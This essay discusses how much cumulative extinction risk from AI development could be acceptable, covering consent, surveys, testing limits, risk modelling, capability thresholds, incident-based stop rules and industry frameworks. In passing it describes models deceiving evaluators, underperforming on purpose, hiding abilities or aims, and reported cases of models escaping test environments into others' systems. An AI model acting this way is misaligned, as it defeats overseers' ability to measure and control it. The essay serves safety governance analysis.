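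Häggström sympathises with concern for the distant future but considers it an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since people alive today are already in danger. He also distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Taken literally, such calculations would make it hard to justify crossing a street, because some estimates of the future population, which assume that people settle other galaxies, are so large that even a 1 in 10^30 chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives.

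### The risk of not proceeding

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction from AI they would accept before wanting to halt it. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own figure is 2 percent. Aaronson reasons that many other things could destroy humanity and that AI might prevent them.

This argument can justify a large total risk from AI if the other dangers are large. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.02 percent risk each year, which safe AI would remove. That adds up to about 2 percent over a century, so someone who cares only about humanity's survival over that century should accept a risk of up to 2 percent from AI.

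If dangers other than AI carry a risk of 0.02 percent a year, a one-year delay lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.02 percentage points, and would be worthwhile if researchers used it to lower the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has more reason to be patient than someone who counts only people now alive, unless the other dangers are very large. The main exceptions are dangers that delay itself creates, such as a stockpile of unused chips or a rival who doesn't wait.

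Some people involved in collider policy discussed a cruder comparison called the *asteroid test*. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent estimates at about 1 in a billion a year. Kent finds this unconvincing. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. Engineers may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk is not fixed.

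### The same ladder under each limit

Each limit implies a different tolerance for the 14 doublings of the illustrative ladder. For annual limits, the table assumes the whole ladder takes ten years. It divides every total equally among the gates.

| Basis for the limit | Total for the ladder | Tolerance per gate |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, including future lives | 1 in 10^21 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Kent, present lives only | 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^15 |
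| Asteroid test | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 140 million |
| Compton | 3 in a million | 1 in 4.7 million |
| Jones, γ = 3, faster growth | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| Aaronson | 2% | 0.14% |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth | 4.9% | 0.36% |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth and longer lives | 29% | 2.4% |
| Jones, γ = 1.01, faster growth | 35% | 3.0% |
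| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | 22% |

Even without Kent's figure for future lives, the loosest tolerance is about 300 trillion times the strictest. No total falls between three in a million and 1.9 percent. Apart from Compton's wartime figure, the totals below that gap come from comparing AI's harms with other harms, while those above it also count the benefits AI might bring and the harms it might prevent. A council that chose a total of 1 percent would allow over 3,000 times as much risk as Compton did, but only a fifth of the risk acceptable in Jones's model with γ at 2 and faster growth.

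The higher totals are also easy to misuse. They mark the point at which never building AI would be better than building it, so building it at a risk just below them is barely better than giving it up altogether. If waiting a year would make the next step much safer, a council should wait even when the total risk is well within the limit.

Häggström also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each new model. A 2 percent risk at each step would mean a 25 percent risk over the whole escalation.

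### Who may accept the risk?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing them all. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

In medicine, *informed consent* lets each patient refuse treatment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, points out that this does not carry over to projects that affect many people. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large project and make the acceptable total risk for AI effectively zero, but without a veto, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

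Elections within a few countries would still leave most of the world without a vote. An agreement between the United States and China, for example, would cover less than a quarter of the people at risk. Some of those left out may accept more risk than the people who decide. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2 percent, the average American should refuse to use the AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much should accept a total risk of about 10 percent, because extra consumption is worth more to a poorer person. A strict limit chosen by rich countries would therefore deny poor countries growth they might have wanted.

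A fair procedure can give people reason to respect a risk limit, but it can't determine the limit by itself. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Kent wants general agreement on risk limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and a debate that includes experts with no stake in the outcome. Physicists and administrators at Brookhaven instead judged the risk from their own collider without comparing it to any existing limit. For a compute ladder, Kent's advice would mean setting the total acceptable risk before a developer has a model awaiting approval at one of the steps.

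### What surveys have asked

Surveys offer some evidence of how safe people want AI to be, but little about how much total risk they would accept. In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The university puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year. An extinction risk of about 1 in 50 million a year would mean the same expected number of deaths, and is slightly higher than Russell's range. But people who want AI to be as safe as flying may not have thought about extinction, and aviation never puts everyone at risk at once.

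Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten respondents to the same survey would trust AI more if there were safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two" and how much that would affect society. It then offers four policies: accelerate progress, keep the current rate, slow down, or pause indefinitely. Someone who chooses to slow down might accept a risk of 1 in 20 or 1 in a billion, so the answers can't be used to set a limit on total risk.

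In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to pursuing human-level general AI directly. Respondents did not have to specify how much risk would be acceptable.

Researchers could survey people about their Faust parameter directly. They would need to specify the alternative to taking the risk, because someone who would accept a 2 percent risk if the alternative were never having advanced AI might accept far less if the alternative were getting it ten years later.

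## Can such small risks be measured, and what can replace a number?

A limit such as Compton's three in a million helps a council only if someone can tell whether a step stays within it. Tests can't measure risks that small. Careful reasoning can support lower figures than tests can, but the reasoning may be wrong.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose evaluators run n independent trials of a model and see no failures. If the true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). That falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so n trials without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. After a thousand such trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at that confidence level.

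In 1993, two papers worked out what this means for software that people's lives depend on. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that testing could not show that flight software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion. By their rule of thumb, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without a failure has only about even odds of seeing it run for another year without one.

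A gate's tolerance is hard to test because it covers everything a model will do while in use. On the illustrative ladder, a total risk of 1 percent allows 0.072 percent per doubling. If a model will have a million opportunities to cause a catastrophe, each may carry a risk of at most about 7 in 10 billion. Evaluators would need about 4 billion trials without a catastrophe to show that the risk is that low.

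Developers can automate their tests, so they might run billions of them. But the 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, and if the model behaves the same way in trials as it would elsewhere. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. If developers train a model until it stops failing their tests for deception, it may have learned either to be honest or to deceive them better. The test results are the same in both cases, but in the second, training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

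Evaluators also have to run their trials on a weaker model than the one the council is deciding about. Suppose they estimate a 5 percent chance that the next model will differ in a way that makes those trials irrelevant, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. That alone adds a 0.1 percent risk, which exceeds the tolerance, and more trials on the weaker model would not reduce it.

### When the argument may be wrong

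A council that can't show by testing that a risk is small has to argue that it is. It might argue that the new model lacks a skill it would need to escape, or that monitors would catch the attempt. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined the limits of such arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider as their main example.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

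P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is right. The reasoning can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case (as it did for Castle Bravo's designers), or in the calculation. The formula for total risk has the same form as Bishop and colleagues' bound for doubtful failure rates, so once the stated risk is far below the chance of a mistake, lowering it further barely reduces the total risk.

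Nobody knows how often careful arguments about frontier models would fail. Suppose the council can never be more than 99.9 percent confident that such an argument is sound, and has no other grounds for limiting the risk when one fails. If the 14 gates on the illustrative ladder rely on independent arguments, the chance that all of them are sound is at most 0.999^14, or about 98.6 percent. The council then can't justify a total risk estimate below about 1.4 percent, even if the risk estimated in each argument is one in a trillion for its step.

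On these assumptions, the council cannot support a total risk of 1 percent if compute doubles at each step. It could do so with ten gates or fewer, but each step would then be larger and the argument for it probably weaker. Supporting Compton's limit over 14 gates would require the chance of error in each argument to be below about 1 in 4.7 million.

The 1.4 percent floor is not a forecast, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the council had other reasons to think that the chance of catastrophe would be at most 10 percent even if the argument failed, the floor would fall to 0.14 percent. Collider physicists had such reasons from cosmic ray evidence.

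A second argument at each gate could lower the floor too. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong one time in a million, and the floor over 14 gates is 14 in a million. But two arguments about the same model are rarely independent. The claim that a model lacks a skill and the claim that monitors would catch it may both assume that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

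### The dispute over AI estimates

Some critics think numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poor to use at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events. Astronomers can partly deduce the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the many small impacts they have observed. Where neither method works, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar past event and no reliable theory for AI takeover, so they regard the published figures as guesses.

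In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters gave varying estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. If they had voted on a ladder that capped extinction risk at 1 percent, the median forecaster would have allowed it and the median AI expert would have refused. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. According to MIRI, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts was 5 percent for some wordings and 10 percent for others.

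These results test whether estimates are consistent, not whether they are accurate. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be proved wrong until then. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95 percent likely to score better. The number is so large partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still an enormous number for one person.

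Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters, and one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, worry about the opposite bias, since a company that needs a low estimate to release a model can exploit the uncertainty to produce one. A council would probably face both biases.

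The two papers also concern different decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government that restricts AI because a risk forecast is high, and they object that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On a compute ladder, a developer would ask to impose a risk on everyone else because the forecast is low. If the estimates are too unreliable to justify a restriction, they are also too unreliable to show that a step meets a tolerance of 0.072 percent. The burden of proof therefore determines which side this unreliability helps.

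In 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued that companies should set risk thresholds, meaning limits on the probability and severity of harm, and use them to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to change what it considers acceptable after seeing an estimate. They expected thresholds to play a larger role in decisions if estimates improved.

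Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want AI companies to publish numbers for their total risk, including risk from dangers they haven't identified, even if the numbers are guesses. They answer the objection that critics would call the numbers wrong by saying that such criticism is largely the point. It seems right for a council to publish a number too, because outsiders can compare an estimate of 0.05 percent with what evaluators learn later, but they can't do much with "acceptably low". However, the council might start to treat its guess as a measurement.

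### Building an estimate from parts

Later work has tried to make the guesses more disciplined. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first map each path from a hazard to a harm and then estimate how likely and how severe each stage is. They can take some estimates from tests and get the rest by questioning experts in a structured way. They can then combine the estimates by running thousands of simulations that draw each uncertain value at random, or by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how each event changes the chances of others. Companies often stop at a model's test score, which is an input to this calculation and doesn't by itself show how much harm to expect.

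For a gate on a compute ladder, a very simple risk model with invented numbers might look like this. The next model has a 20 percent chance of gaining a dangerous new ability. Evaluators miss the ability 10 percent of the time, and when they find it, their safeguards fail 5 percent of the time. An ability without working safeguards leads to catastrophe in 2 percent of cases. The risk is

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) × 0.02 = 0.058 percent

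This is within the tolerance of 0.072 percent. If evaluators actually miss the ability 30 percent of the time, the risk is 0.13 percent and the council should refuse. The council cannot rely on the risk model's total, but it now knows that the miss rate is worth investigating. Researchers could estimate that rate by hiding known abilities in test models and counting how many the evaluators find, although a future model might hide its abilities better.

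Splitting an estimate among several people can make it harder to manipulate. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors how much an AI system would help with having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. No assessor would then control the final figure. But errors in the same direction multiply when the estimates are combined, so if each of the five figures is a third too low, the final figure is too low by a factor of 7.6.

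Methods from nuclear power also need changes before they suit AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can break a power grid into transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but they can't divide a neural network in the same way. The paper therefore asks assessors to give broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

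Risk bands avoid false precision, but they are wide compared with a risk budget. If assessors put every step's risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the total over 14 steps is somewhere between 0.14 and 1.4 percent. A council with a budget of 1 percent can't tell from this whether all 14 steps fit within it. If it counts each step at the top of its band, it uses up the budget after ten steps, although the true total by then may be only 0.1 percent.

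Touzet and colleagues also compare five industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They find each combines probabilities with fixed guarantees for the worst events. Aviation, for example, forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. AI developers can't yet give comparable guarantees because they don't understand their models well enough, so Touzet and colleagues call for research on systems that can be proved safe.

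It is too early to say whether any of this makes estimates of catastrophe accurate. Touzet and colleagues write that validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk are still needed. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still counted estimating likelihood and deciding what risk to accept among the field's open problems.

### Capability thresholds

A council might instead base its decisions on things it can observe or compare more easily. AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. For instance, a company might require stronger protection against theft before continuing work on a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

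Some thresholds are quite precise. One of OpenAI's applies when AI produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies use vaguer language, such as "meaningful uplift" with no definition of "meaningful".

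A capability threshold applies to the level a model reaches, not the size of the last increase, so a developer can't evade it by taking small steps. If the parties never let anyone cross the threshold, it would limit how much danger further steps could add. Models below it would still carry state risk, which accumulates every year. But companies usually add safeguards when they reach a threshold and then continue. Used this way, a threshold governs one step at a time and doesn't limit the total risk.

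A capability threshold also relies on evaluations. Collman and colleagues point out that these give only a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later get more out of the model and it may underperform on purpose. Any choice of threshold implies a view of how likely harm is below it, as COSPAR's spore limits did for Mars. Koessler and colleagues would make that view explicit by first choosing a risk threshold and then working out the capability at which a model would exceed it.

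### As low as reasonably practicable

A council could also borrow the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which would require safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the rule vague and say it encourages too much caution and stifles innovation.

On a compute ladder, the opposite problem may be worse. ALARP requires reducing each step's risk only as far as existing methods allow, so it permits a dangerous step if nobody knows how to make it safer. Suppose the best safeguards cut each step's risk from 2 to 0.5 percent. Fourteen fully compliant steps would still carry a total risk of 6.8 percent. British inspectors avoid this by combining ALARP with an upper limit on risk, but that limit is itself a probability.

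The outcome also depends on which precautions count as practicable. A council could nearly always lower the risk of a step by waiting another year while researchers learned more. If delay counts as a safeguard, then under ALARP the council must compare the danger of going ahead with what would be lost by waiting.

### Comparing a step with the risk of waiting

The council could decide by that comparison alone. It would estimate the risk of taking the step now, the risk of taking it after another year of research, and the risk that the year of waiting would add, for instance because existing models stay in use or a rival catches up. If the step carries a 0.5 percent risk now and a 0.3 percent risk in a year, and waiting adds 0.1 percent, the council should wait.

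This comparison needs less accurate estimates than an absolute limit does. If both step risks are really five times higher, waiting is still better. But if both are five times lower, the council should go ahead, because research would then save only 0.04 percentage points, less than the 0.1 lost by waiting a year. The council can therefore choose correctly despite some errors in scale, but it still needs to know roughly how large the risks are.

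The rule also sets no limit on cumulative risk. Once delaying for more research adds at least as much risk as the research removes, the rule approves every remaining step, however large the total risk. In a race it could make matters worse, since each developer could cite the other as the reason waiting is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

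### Stopping after an incident

A stop rule triggered by incidents can limit the total risk without an estimate of the risk at each step. Suppose the parties permanently end the escalation at the first serious incident, such as a model escaping its developers' control. Let f be the chance that such an incident is catastrophic rather than a near miss. The escalation can then cause a catastrophe only if the first incident is catastrophic, so the total risk is at most f, however many steps the parties take.

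The limit weakens if the parties investigate, fix the problem and resume. If they stop for good only after the kth incident, the bound rises to

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 10 percent, stopping at the first incident limits cumulative risk to 10 percent, and stopping at the third limits it to 27 percent. If the parties may resume after every incident, there is no limit. NASA resumed shuttle flights after losing Challenger, with no limit on how many times it could resume, and later lost Columbia.

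The rule also depends on noticing the near misses. If evaluators detect only a fraction d of them, the bound on a ladder that stops at the first detected incident becomes

f / (f + (1 − f) × d)

If one incident in 100 is catastrophic and evaluators notice every near miss, the total risk is at most 1 percent. If they notice only one near miss in ten, it can reach 9 percent. A model that conceals its aims until it can succeed would make f very high and d very low, so the rule would offer little protection. Developers might also hide incidents so that they can keep increasing compute, and Finke warns that someone could likewise stage accidents to keep a cap in place.

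Serious incidents have already happened. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. A rule that counted these as serious would already have stopped a ladder. The parties would need to define a serious incident before they started, because every developer would have a reason to argue afterwards that its case didn't qualify. They would also have to withdraw dangerous models when they stopped, or state risk would keep accumulating.

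Of these four substitutes, only the incident rule limits total risk over any number of steps, and only if the parties stop permanently and detect most near misses. It replaces many estimates of per-step risk with estimates of f and d, which evaluators could at least begin to study from real incidents.

### What frameworks and laws require

AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. None defined the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

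Some frameworks define the harm. OpenAI's defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's uses a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of attack, but has no equivalent for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind's describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and without explicit criteria for accepting risk. If a company defines a disaster but gives no probability, readers still don't know how high a chance of that disaster it would accept.

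The scores measure written commitments, so a company could manage risk better than its document suggests. Still, Collman and colleagues found the same gap in five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025, none of which gave an acceptable level of residual risk or a method for estimating it. They also noticed that Anthropic had deleted an earlier promise to plan its finances for a possible pause. Without a limit for any one model, these frameworks could not set a cumulative limit for a series of models.

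European law requires a judgment about risk but doesn't set a numerical limit. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of certain high-risk systems must judge the overall residual risk to be "acceptable". The code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to explain why their model's risk is acceptable. They may include probability estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability and no cumulative limit across successive models. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but a developer can't violate a risk limit that its framework doesn't contain.

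The White House accord of September 2026 concentrates on who checks a company's work. The two-page document calls for internal controls on models, a team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Mascellino and Deutscher, 2026) does not mention a maximum probability of catastrophe or a limit on cumulative risk among the accord's terms. An auditor could confirm that every control works as intended without learning how much risk remains.

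Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The signatories could use those standards to require an estimate of residual risk for each new model and a running total across models, so that the auditors would have figures to challenge.
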